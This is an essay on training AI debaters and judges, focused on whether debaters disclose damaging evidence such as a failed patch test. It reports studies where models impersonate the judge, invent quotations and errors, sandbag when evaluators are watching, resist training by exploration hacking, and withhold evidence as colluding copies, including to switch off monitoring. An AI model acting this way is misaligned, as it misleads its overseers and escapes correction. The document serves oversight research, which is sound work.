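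Bronder's work shows how such counts can go wrong. He ran each of four games ten times, and in three of them no outcome occurred more than seven times, so one debate per condition would prove little. Software also misread some of the player's messages, and recorded one containing the words "But I do not halt yet" as a declaration that the quest was complete. People would therefore have to check a sample of the transcripts, with separate categories for a clear report, a half-sentence and a failure described as something else.

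A debater may also recognise the planted failure as a test. Claude's note to the evaluator in the 50-question experiment shows that even older models could notice that someone was assessing them, and a model that notices may be more candid than usual. Placing the failure in a long, realistic log would make the test less obvious, but the debater would also be more likely to miss the failure by accident.

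It would be easier to start with existing debates. Michael and colleagues released their debates as a dataset, and the fictional-worlds experiment has public transcripts and a written justification for each correct answer. Someone could mark the facts that decide each question and count how often each side revealed them first. Both debaters had the full text in those experiments, so the count would measure how often a debater volunteers evidence that its opponent can also see.

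## What changes when debaters are trained on the judge's score

A debater that is only instructed starts every debate with the same weights, so fooling the judge with a trick in one debate doesn't make it more likely to use that trick in the next. Training on the judge's score makes a debater more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An instructed model may never find a flaw in the scoring, but a model in training is rewarded each time it exploits one.

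### How a score becomes a habit

In a common form of reinforcement learning, Alice writes several versions of a statement for the same debate, and the reward for each version is the judge's final belief in her answer. Software then adjusts her weights to make versions with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This is repeated over many debates.

Suppose one version in five omits the failed test. Those versions earn 0.90 and the rest earn 0.33, for an average of about 0.44. The versions that omit the test score 0.46 above the average and those that disclose it score 0.11 below, so the update makes omission more likely.

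Training can also make a rare trick common. For example, Alice can score higher by burying the failed test in half a sentence than by reporting it clearly. If an instructed model buries it in one draft in a thousand, the flaw hardly matters, since even a set of 16 drafts would contain such a draft less than 2% of the time. But suppose, for illustration, that each round of training multiplies the odds of burying by 1.1. After 75 rounds Alice buries the failure in more than half of her drafts, and after 150 rounds in nearly all of them. Training can only reinforce moves that she sometimes makes, so a model could avoid a high-scoring move to keep training from strengthening it, which is called exploration hacking.

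Training on checklists has already produced this kind of result. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which 90.2% of the marks were for including required items. Training raised the share of these items that the model included from 27.6% to 42.5%. Its ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality. A grader using the checklist preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the checklist preferred the original model's on 78.4%.

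A better grader would not have solved this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a grader can apply every checklist item correctly and still favour the worse answer, because the checklist rewards coverage more directly than it penalises wordiness, errors and irrelevance. The survey adds that a model can satisfy some safety items with a stock disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor. Alice could similarly attach a stock paragraph of trivial admissions to any patch.

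### The first trained debaters

Two earlier experiments trained debaters on questions about stories that the judge could not read. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) rewarded versions of Claude 2 for how strongly the judge favoured their answer, and trained the judge alongside them on the correct answers. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. That comparison pooled debaters of every strength, so the gain reflects a better judge. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

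In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to persuade a fixed judge. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training, but they found no such trend when they trained consultants, which argue for one answer without an opponent. Much of debate's advantage disappeared when the judge read two consultants side by side, one for each answer, which suggests that hearing both sides mattered more than hearing them rebut each other.

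### Training with and without a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper from August 2026, studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the scores. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score while the work gets worse. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

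The team compared three procedures:

- **Answer only:** Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- **Answer and critic:** Bob, the same model with a different prompt, criticises the solution before the judge decides.
- **Answer, critic and rebuttal:** Alice also replies to Bob.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The team kept the correct answers out of this training and used them only to measure the results. They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth.

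With the answer alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. She learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

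With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice did not develop the same tricks, although she still took shortcuts. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the team trained directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain from adding a critic is small. The team estimates a 99.9% chance that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The more important result is that accuracy held up after the peak. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that deteriorates after its peak is risky to use.

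The team then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words.

| Procedure | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Reliability falls steadily | Reliability falls fastest |
| Answer and critic | Reliability holds for much longer | Better than answer only, but Bob often bluffs successfully |
| Answer, critic and rebuttal | No further benefit in early tests | Most reliable, with accuracy close to that of the standard judge with a critic |

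The rebuttal helped the weaker judge even though neither debater behaved well. Before Alice had a rebuttal, Bob had learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that she had misread the problem. Once she could reply, Alice used bold type, capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

### Training away an instruction to be candid

The study's evidence on disclosure comes from Bob. His usual prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered. Confirming a solution meant making an admission against his own side. He often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training. He looked for steps that Alice had skipped, which was useful, and quibbled over wording, such as whether a number had to be real. A second prompt that told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice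 led to the same behaviour. The team describes this from transcripts and doesn't report how often he conceded, but the decline in concessions fits his reward, since he earned nothing from the votes that Alice won.

Training also overrode some instructions to deceive. When the team told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, and once wrote in her solution, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, her accuracy peaked about as high as usual, because correct answers were easier to defend. But a Bob told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors after training, and the judge kept believing him. Training therefore overrode the instruction to deceive only where deception lost votes. Similarly, an instruction to report failed tests would probably survive training only if reporting them did not lose votes.

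Adding an opponent also means that a second player can fool the judge. Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting each critique to between 50 and 150 words stopped this, but the team concedes that the limits also leave less room to explain a subtle error. The team also discusses a concurrent experiment in which accuracy rose while a critic won with spurious objections.

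To expose an omission, Bob must also convince the judge. In a separate test, Bob learned to judge Alice's solutions correctly when the team rewarded him for it, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

The results on smaller sets of problems suggest why tricks for persuading the judge carry over so easily to new problems. Training on only a fifth of the problems hurt learning to solve new ones more than it hurt learning to persuade the judge. The team's explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the question. The same could apply to thoroughness, because a debater must know a particular case to find the evidence that damages it but can use the same ways of seeming thorough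 in any case.

Bob could see the problem and Alice's whole solution, so the study did not test cases where only one debater has the evidence. Only Alice's hidden reasoning was private. She may have noted doubts there and left them out of her solution, but the results cover verdicts and accuracy, not how often she left out doubts.

### When the rewards are right and little is learned

A scoring rule can also fail because training doesn't find the behaviour it favours. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested a design called prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had proposed the year before. It addresses obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw among so many steps that the honest side cannot locate it. The game works as follows:

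1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one, ideally the claim on which the estimator is most mistaken, and breaks that down in turn.
4. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted checker decides whether it is true.

In theory, a prover that makes true claims and breaks them down properly comes out ahead on average, and a dishonest one loses if the estimator's probabilities are accurate. Guan and Hou therefore penalised the estimator by the squared gap between its probability and the checker's verdict, and rewarded the prover for exposing mistaken probabilities and reaching correct answers. Both roles started from the same Llama model, which had 1 billion parameters in the main run and up to 8 billion in others. The questions were about long stories, and larger commercial models acted as the checker.

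Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near one half even though it had the story.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. Poorly chosen claims made the checker's verdicts noisy, noisy verdicts kept the estimator from improving, and a poor estimator gave the prover no consistent pattern to exploit. They call the failure structural rather than a product of scale, but that is hard to accept because the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and no direct training in how to break down a claim. The main run also had at most 100 rounds, with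 a prover update every fifth round, so the prover had only about 20 chances to change. Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but their measurements mostly show a prover that hardly changed.

Even so, the patch example shows how noise can hide a correct incentive. Suppose thoroughness makes up half of Alice's score and Bob exposes an omission half the time. Alice scores 0.67 whenever she discloses the failure. If she stays silent, she scores 0.95 when Bob misses it and 0.17 when he catches it, for an average of 0.56. Disclosure is the better policy, but silence scores much higher in half of the debates where she tries it. It takes about 50 debates in which she stays silent for the difference in averages to reach twice its standard error. A long training run would reveal the difference, but a short one might reinforce whichever policy happened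 to score higher.

### Measuring which debater the score favours

A developer would like to know which way a score pushes before training a model on it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure called the agent score difference. They run the same procedure twice, once with an agent that argues for the true answer and once with an agent that argues for the false one. In each run they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the agent defends:

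agent score difference = log(probability when the agent is truthful) − log(probability when it lies)

If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. A positive difference means the score rewards truthfulness.

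The agent score difference can disagree with the judge's accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever answer the agent chooses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be over 90% accurate on them. But the judge would believe a lie just as readily, so the agent score difference would be zero. In their small test, with 100 questions and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate had the best agent score difference. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer without hearing anyone, apparently because talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

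The same comparison works for disclosure if both versions of Alice defend the same answer. One reports the failed test and the other omits it. Since Alice's reward is a plain probability, it is simplest to subtract her scores without taking logarithms, and to use the whole score on which she would train. These values come from the earlier calculations:

| Design | Alice discloses | Alice omits | Difference |
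|---|---|---|---|
| Face-value judge, no exposure | 0.33 | 0.90 | −0.57 |
| Sceptical judge who thinks it 90% likely that she has the result | 0.33 | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| Bob exposes the omission 90% of the time | 0.33 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Bob exposes it half the time, and thoroughness is half the score | 0.67 | 0.56 | +0.11 |

Only the last design would train Alice to disclose. A developer could repeat the measurement during training to see whether its sign changes as Alice gets better at burying evidence or Bob gets better at finding it.

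The measure depends on how well a prompt can imitate the two kinds of debater. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence for truthful and lying agents. A model told to omit the failed test may do it clumsily, perhaps by leaving a gap in the numbering. A model that learned omission in training would have lost points for every clumsy attempt. A positive difference at the start of training may therefore disappear by the end.

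### Paying for a confession separately

In all these designs, one score covers both winning and disclosing. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) instead describes separate rewards for an answer and a confession. After the model answers, it is prompted to list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether it did, and state any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards this confession for honesty alone, and nothing in it can raise or lower the reward for the answer.

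Suppose Alice argues for the patch, omits the failed test and earns 0.90. Afterwards she must say whether she left anything out. If she admits it, she keeps the 0.90 and can earn the confession reward as well. Let h be the chance that the grader accepts a true admission and f the chance that it accepts a false denial. Admission pays better whenever

h > f.

In this condition, she no longer gains 0.57 by hiding the test. With separate rewards, she doesn't have to give up any persuasion to disclose, as she would with a combined score, so getting her to disclose the most damaging evidence is no harder than getting her to disclose a trivial fault.

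Rewarding a model for honest confessions can work even if the grader can sometimes be fooled. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, give the example of a model with a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests earns more reward on average. But if a lie in the confession also succeeds half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying as long as the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time. They expect this to be common, because a model that cheated can show how it did so, and a grader can check one admitted fault more easily than search for every possible one.

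OpenAI tested the idea by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking. Across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations left unconfessed would be higher. Most of the failures to confess seemed to come from confusion about the instructions or from mistakes the model had not detected.

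In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting to score both the answer and the confession. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. The grader's verdicts on the answers got worse over training, but the confessions got more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every violation. This is good evidence that a flawed grader can corrupt the reward for answers without corrupting the reward for confessions. However, the fault in this experiment is easy to check once somebody points it out, as the failed test would be.

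Later results are more mixed. Barak and colleagues found that, after a newer round of training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to name the misbehaviour as a failure in its confession. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the prompt said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay under the limit.

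A related method teaches models to confess by training them on conversations in which a model answers a factual question, sometimes falsely, and then says truthfully whether it lied. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) reports that questioning models trained this way revealed hidden objectives with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98 out of 1. The original model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. In a follow-up from spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that, as a side effect, the trained model made more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training conversations.

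None of this guarantees that Alice would confess to an omission. A false claim about her work needs supporting detail that a grader can check, but "I left nothing out" needs none. A grader that has no test log and has never heard of the third test will accept that denial almost every time. With f that close to 1, she gains almost nothing by being honest. Barak and colleagues see a similar limit, since a model might confess honestly only to what people know to ask about. The grader would need the log for at least a random sample of debates.

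The debate's instructions also affect what a confession reveals, because OpenAI's confessions report whether the model did what it should have done. If Alice's only instruction is to argue for the patch, she can omit the failed test and truthfully report that she followed her instructions. The prompt would have to require her to disclose damaging evidence, or the confession request would have to include a direct question about the strongest evidence she left out.

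Separate rewards also leave Alice with the same reason to omit the test from the debate. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. The judge still ends the debate at 0.90, and whoever decides on the patch has to read the confession and revise that figure to 0.33. They can use the confession to make that decision, but if they also based her debate reward on it, confessing would again lower that reward by 0.57. A model that aimed to get the patch installed for reasons other than its score would still have an incentive not to confess.

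## Evidence that neither debater has reason to reveal

In a zero-sum debate, any fact that would move the judge's final belief would earn points for one debater, who therefore has a reason to report it. This argument doesn't cover facts that leave the score unchanged. It also assumes that the debater who would gain knows the fact, can explain it and cares about the score more than anything else. When one of these assumptions fails, both debaters may stay silent, in which case adding an opponent doesn't help the judge learn the fact.

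### Facts that matter to people but not to the question

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether the patch will crash the company's software, and the patch also sends customer records to the patch's vendor. Sending the records doesn't affect the chance of a crash, so evidence of it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the judge's probability. Either debater would waste a turn by mentioning it, even though the company would want to know.

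A thoroughness score that covers only damaging evidence doesn't count the records, because they damage neither side's case. A checklist could include a question about what data the patch sends elsewhere, if its writer thought of that. A sceptical judge can't pressure either debater to reveal the records, because its inferences about privacy don't affect its verdict about crashes. The completeness question fails too, because the missing fact wouldn't change the verdict.

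One remedy is to debate whether the company should install the patch, because Bob would then gain by reporting the data transfer. But the judge would also have to weigh privacy against reliability, and the debaters would have to fit more facts into the same number of turns because the question is broader.

### Facts that neither debater knows

Experimenters often use two copies of one model as debaters. Because the copies have the same weights, they are likely to overlook the same things. Suppose the patch fails on leap days, and each debater has a 70% chance of noticing. If they notice independently, both miss the fault 9% of the time. If they always notice the same things, both miss it 30% of the time, as often as one debater would alone. If the fault is in a software library and became public only after the model was trained, neither copy will have learned about it in training.

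Even if Bob and Alice have identical weights, Bob may notice more because he is instructed to look for faults. A thoroughness score could make Alice search harder if she expects to lose points for faults that come out later. But it can't make her disclose something she hasn't found, and a sceptical judge would only penalise her for not disclosing evidence she doesn't have. The completeness question also fails here, as it does whenever Bob doesn't know the missing fact.

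A designer could do more about the cause by using a different model as Bob or letting him run the code. But even models from different developers may share much of their training data, so their mistakes won't be fully independent.

### Flaws that both debaters know exist but cannot find

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong, but neither can say where. Suppose Alice defends a faulty patch with 100 claims that together imply it is safe. Each claim is about a different part of the program, and one is false, but finding it would mean checking them all. Bob has seen enough similar patches to know that the conclusion is wrong, but he can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

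This is an obfuscated argument. A dishonest Bob could make the same vague complaint about a sound argument, and the judge has no easy way to tell the two cases apart. If the judge starts at even odds, checks one claim at random and finds it true, the probability that the argument is sound rises only to 0.503. After 50 successful checks it is only 0.67, and the judge has done half the work that the debate was supposed to save.

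Elizabeth Barnes reported the problem in 2020, after further human debates about physics. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that such arguments emerged naturally in those experiments, which suggests that AI debaters might start using them during training too.

A thoroughness score may make matters worse, because an account with 100 claims looks thorough. Bob can't name anything Alice left out, so he can't trigger a deduction or win a debate about completeness. A judge who distrusts all long arguments will reject the sound ones too. The most promising earlier rule requires Alice to state how likely her conclusion is to be true, since she knows it is false even though she can't locate the error. But the judge still needs a way to discourage her from lying about that probability.

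Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change who loses when nobody can find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice breaks a claim into smaller ones and Bob gives each a probability. Alice must then pick one of those probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of two smaller claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.5, and Alice can't reliably identify the one he has underestimated, so on average she loses. If both claims were true and she knew it, she could say that either probability was too low and win.

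But Bob can also defeat some sound arguments. If a conclusion requires 100 independent claims to be true and he gives each a probability of 0.99, the conclusion looks only 37% likely. None of his numbers is off by more than 0.01, so Alice has very little to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. A case that rests on several overlapping tests can be stable, but one that rests on a long series of claims that must all be true often isn't. When an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects a true conclusion, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as erring on the side of safety.

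In their July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, caused by how they had defined stability, and that three of them found and fixed it. In practice, the small models that Guan and Hou trained on this game learned little.

Even a working version would not replace disclosure. It lets Bob express doubt about the argument he has been shown, but if only Alice knows about the failed test, he has no particular reason to doubt that two good results make the patch 90% likely to be safe.

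### Debaters with aims outside the score

Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of a model that aims to get the patch installed, perhaps because the patch switches off some monitoring of the model. Bob knows about the failed test and would earn 0.57 by reporting it. If his report would stop the installation, and he values the installation at more than 0.57, he says nothing. Because the debaters share a goal, they are no longer really opponents, even though the scoring is still zero-sum.

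Increasing Bob's reward for exposing omissions means he gives up more by staying silent, and this may be enough if his other aim is weak. Holland and colleagues similarly argue that a debater can gain more by pursuing another aim than from a reward for accurate reports. The completeness question offers little protection, because Bob can withhold the test from the second debate as easily as from the first.

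A sceptical judge does better because it doesn't need Bob's cooperation, though it still has to know that the third test exists and that Alice has seen the result.

### A safety case that depends on honest debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, examine what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their sketch, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

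1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither can earn more by changing its strategy.
2. In that equilibrium, the system gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of errors small while the company uses the system.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Debaters who hold back evidence threaten the first claim. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about. If Bob did this, his score would eventually stop rising, just as it would if he had found the best arguments, so the developer can't detect exploration hacking from the score alone.

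The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't giving up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues say plainly that they don't know how to obtain such guarantees, but they offer several early ideas:

- Draw many drafts from a trusted model and keep the best. If these beat the debater's own arguments, the debater has probably left something untried.
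- Train a separate model to predict how much more reward further exploration would bring.
- Stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't exploration hacking.
- Examine the model's internal workings for signs that training ended because of poor exploration. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new methods of this kind will be necessary.

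In the patch example, further training might lead Bob to mention the failed test, which would reduce Alice's reward from 0.90 to 0.33. But if he shares her aim and still doesn't mention the test, her reward stays at 0.90 and she passes the check. A trusted model avoids this problem, but it may be too weak to recognise the evidence the debaters are withholding.

Buhl and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic about this research because it replaces the vague question of whether a model is scheming with the more precise question of whether it is forgoing reward. They add that exploration guarantees are much more useful when the reward is right. If a debater scores higher by burying the failed test in half a sentence, a debater that explores every strategy will learn to do so.

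### Whether training reaches honest play

Willing debaters may also fail to reach the honest equilibrium, because they have to learn which arguments the judge accepts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a proposer repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question and supports its answer with one of two arguments. One argument establishes the right answer whatever the responder says, while with the other the verdict depends on the responder's reply. The proposer starts at random, repeats whatever wins and changes whatever loses.

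A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the argument the responder could refute. If the responder doesn't refute it, the proposer wins and never has a reason to change. The expected share of wrong answers is then at least a quarter, however long the process continues.

If we judge the responder's strategy by how many rounds it loses in the worst case, every strategy looks equally good, including never refuting anything, because the proposer always has an unbeatable argument in that case and the responder loses every round. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the responder could have avoided. By that standard, the responder should always argue against the proposer, and the expected number of wrong answers in the example falls to at most 1.5 in total. A responder trained on its average score would also normally learn to refute weak arguments.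 The example therefore shows a flaw in one definition of good play, but it does not show that trained debaters are likely to leave arguments unrefuted.

Lechner and colleagues also construct a case in which opposing debaters can be wrong in half the rounds even by the better standard, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of being right, which a developer who doesn't know the answers can't reward directly. A shared reward for convincing the judge would bring back the risk that the debaters agree on a lie.

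Another of their results shows that a judge's random errors don't always average out. In the safety-case sketch, Buhl and colleagues expect them to do so over training and worry mainly about systematic errors. In an artificial example from Lechner and colleagues, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge is always reliable, but at least 150 if the judge gives wrong verdicts in an average of 100 randomly chosen rounds.

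### Tests of models that resist training

The sketch called for test models that deliberately hack their exploration, so that researchers could try out countermeasures. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built some from Qwen3-14B, a small open model. One wrote code normally but introduced subtle bugs when it saw a sign that a safety team was evaluating it. It passed about 65% of the test cases without the sign and 20% with it. When the researchers then rewarded it for passing the tests, the most thoroughly prepared version hardly improved on the tasks with the sign and kept performing well on the others.

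This can work because training changes a model's behavior only when some of its answers earn more reward than others. On multiple-choice biology questions, a model taught to answer incorrectly was still sometimes right, and training raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another model followed a fixed rule unrelated to the question, and its accuracy stayed flat. Bob could similarly resist training if he never mentioned the failed test. If he occasionally mentioned it, he would earn a high reward each time and start mentioning it more often.

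Instructing a model to underperform had a weaker effect than training it to do so. On a programming task, a model prompted to underperform recovered its normal performance within 100 training steps, while a model that Jang and colleagues had trained to underperform continued to do so for more than 500. A debater that withholds evidence only because of its prompt may therefore soon stop when training rewards disclosure.

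The countermeasures worked well on these models. A second model that read only their outputs could tell them apart from models that really lacked the ability. Training on examples of good answers also restored the hidden abilities quickly, because the model doesn't have to try those answers first. But to train Bob this way, someone has to write examples in which a debater reveals the evidence. An experimenter can easily do that for a failed test they planted, but nobody can do it for a fact that only the debaters know.

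Jang and colleagues also checked whether leading models would resist training without being taught to. They rarely did when told only that they were in training. In another test, 12 models could read files about their training and the consequences of a high score. Between 17.9% and 23.3% of their responses counted as exploration hacking, and the rate was highest when the files contained the most information. Many other responses discussed the training without acting on it. Another model judged why responses performed poorly, and the scenario gave the models a motive to resist, so these figures aren't estimates of how often models do this in ordinary training.

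None of these experiments involved debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* leaves scheming, deception and tasks without automatic checks to future work. Researchers have evidence that a model can resist training and that they can catch simple cases of this, but they can't yet guarantee that a trained debater has used the best evidence it knows.

### Choosing among truths when the verdict is correct

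Even an exploration guarantee would not ensure full disclosure. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a debater can choose which facts to leave out and still count as honest. They acknowledge that a research paper whose claims are true but subtly misleading might pass a debate about whether any of them are false. Over a long period, such claims could add up to sabotage.

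The sketch would put each finished paper through several debates and accept it only if it passed them all. If each debate independently had a 50% chance of exposing a misleading claim, the claim would survive ten debates only 0.1% of the time. But if the debaters stay silent because the question doesn't cover the claim, they will stay silent in all ten. Buhl and colleagues also propose debating the system's individual actions while it prepares the paper, and resetting it between projects to make coordination harder. They warn that resetting may not be enough, because copies of the same system might coordinate without exchanging messages.

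Holland and colleagues study this freedom to choose among truths. In one of their examples, a debater argues that a bridge is unsafe and chooses evidence that also suggests that neglected maintenance is the cause. Suppose the bridge also has a design fault. Alice, who argues that the bridge is unsafe, can win with the maintenance records alone and wants the maintenance team to be blamed. Her opponent, Bob, would hurt his own case by mentioning the design fault. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but the owners may then repair it without correcting the design.

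The design fault hurts Bob's case, so he should lose thoroughness points for omitting it. But Alice is the one who could expose the omission, and she prefers not to. If the judge were sceptical of Bob's silence, the judge would only become more certain that the bridge is unsafe. The completeness question doesn't help either, because the missing fact would barely change a verdict that is already correct. A separate debate about why the bridge is unsafe would give someone a reason to mention the design, but someone would first have to think of holding that debate.

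Holland and colleagues show that, in their mathematical version of debate, a debater can pursue a second aim without noticeably reducing its chance of winning, while making only claims accurate enough to survive a challenge. They propose letting the cross-examiner challenge a pattern across recent rounds as well as a single claim, because a slight slant that looks like ordinary error in one round becomes detectable if it persists. Checking four times as many rounds halves the smallest persistent slant that the check can catch. With this check, a debater who is right and reports without a slant still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose slant is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time.

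The extra work falls on the verifier, which has the least capacity to spare. It has to audit a whole series of rounds instead of one disputed claim, while the debaters do no extra work in each round. Holland and colleagues also limit their guarantee to the particular strategy they studied. Their check compares each reported probability with answers from an outside source, but there is no such source for how much of a fair account of the bridge should be about maintenance and how much about design.
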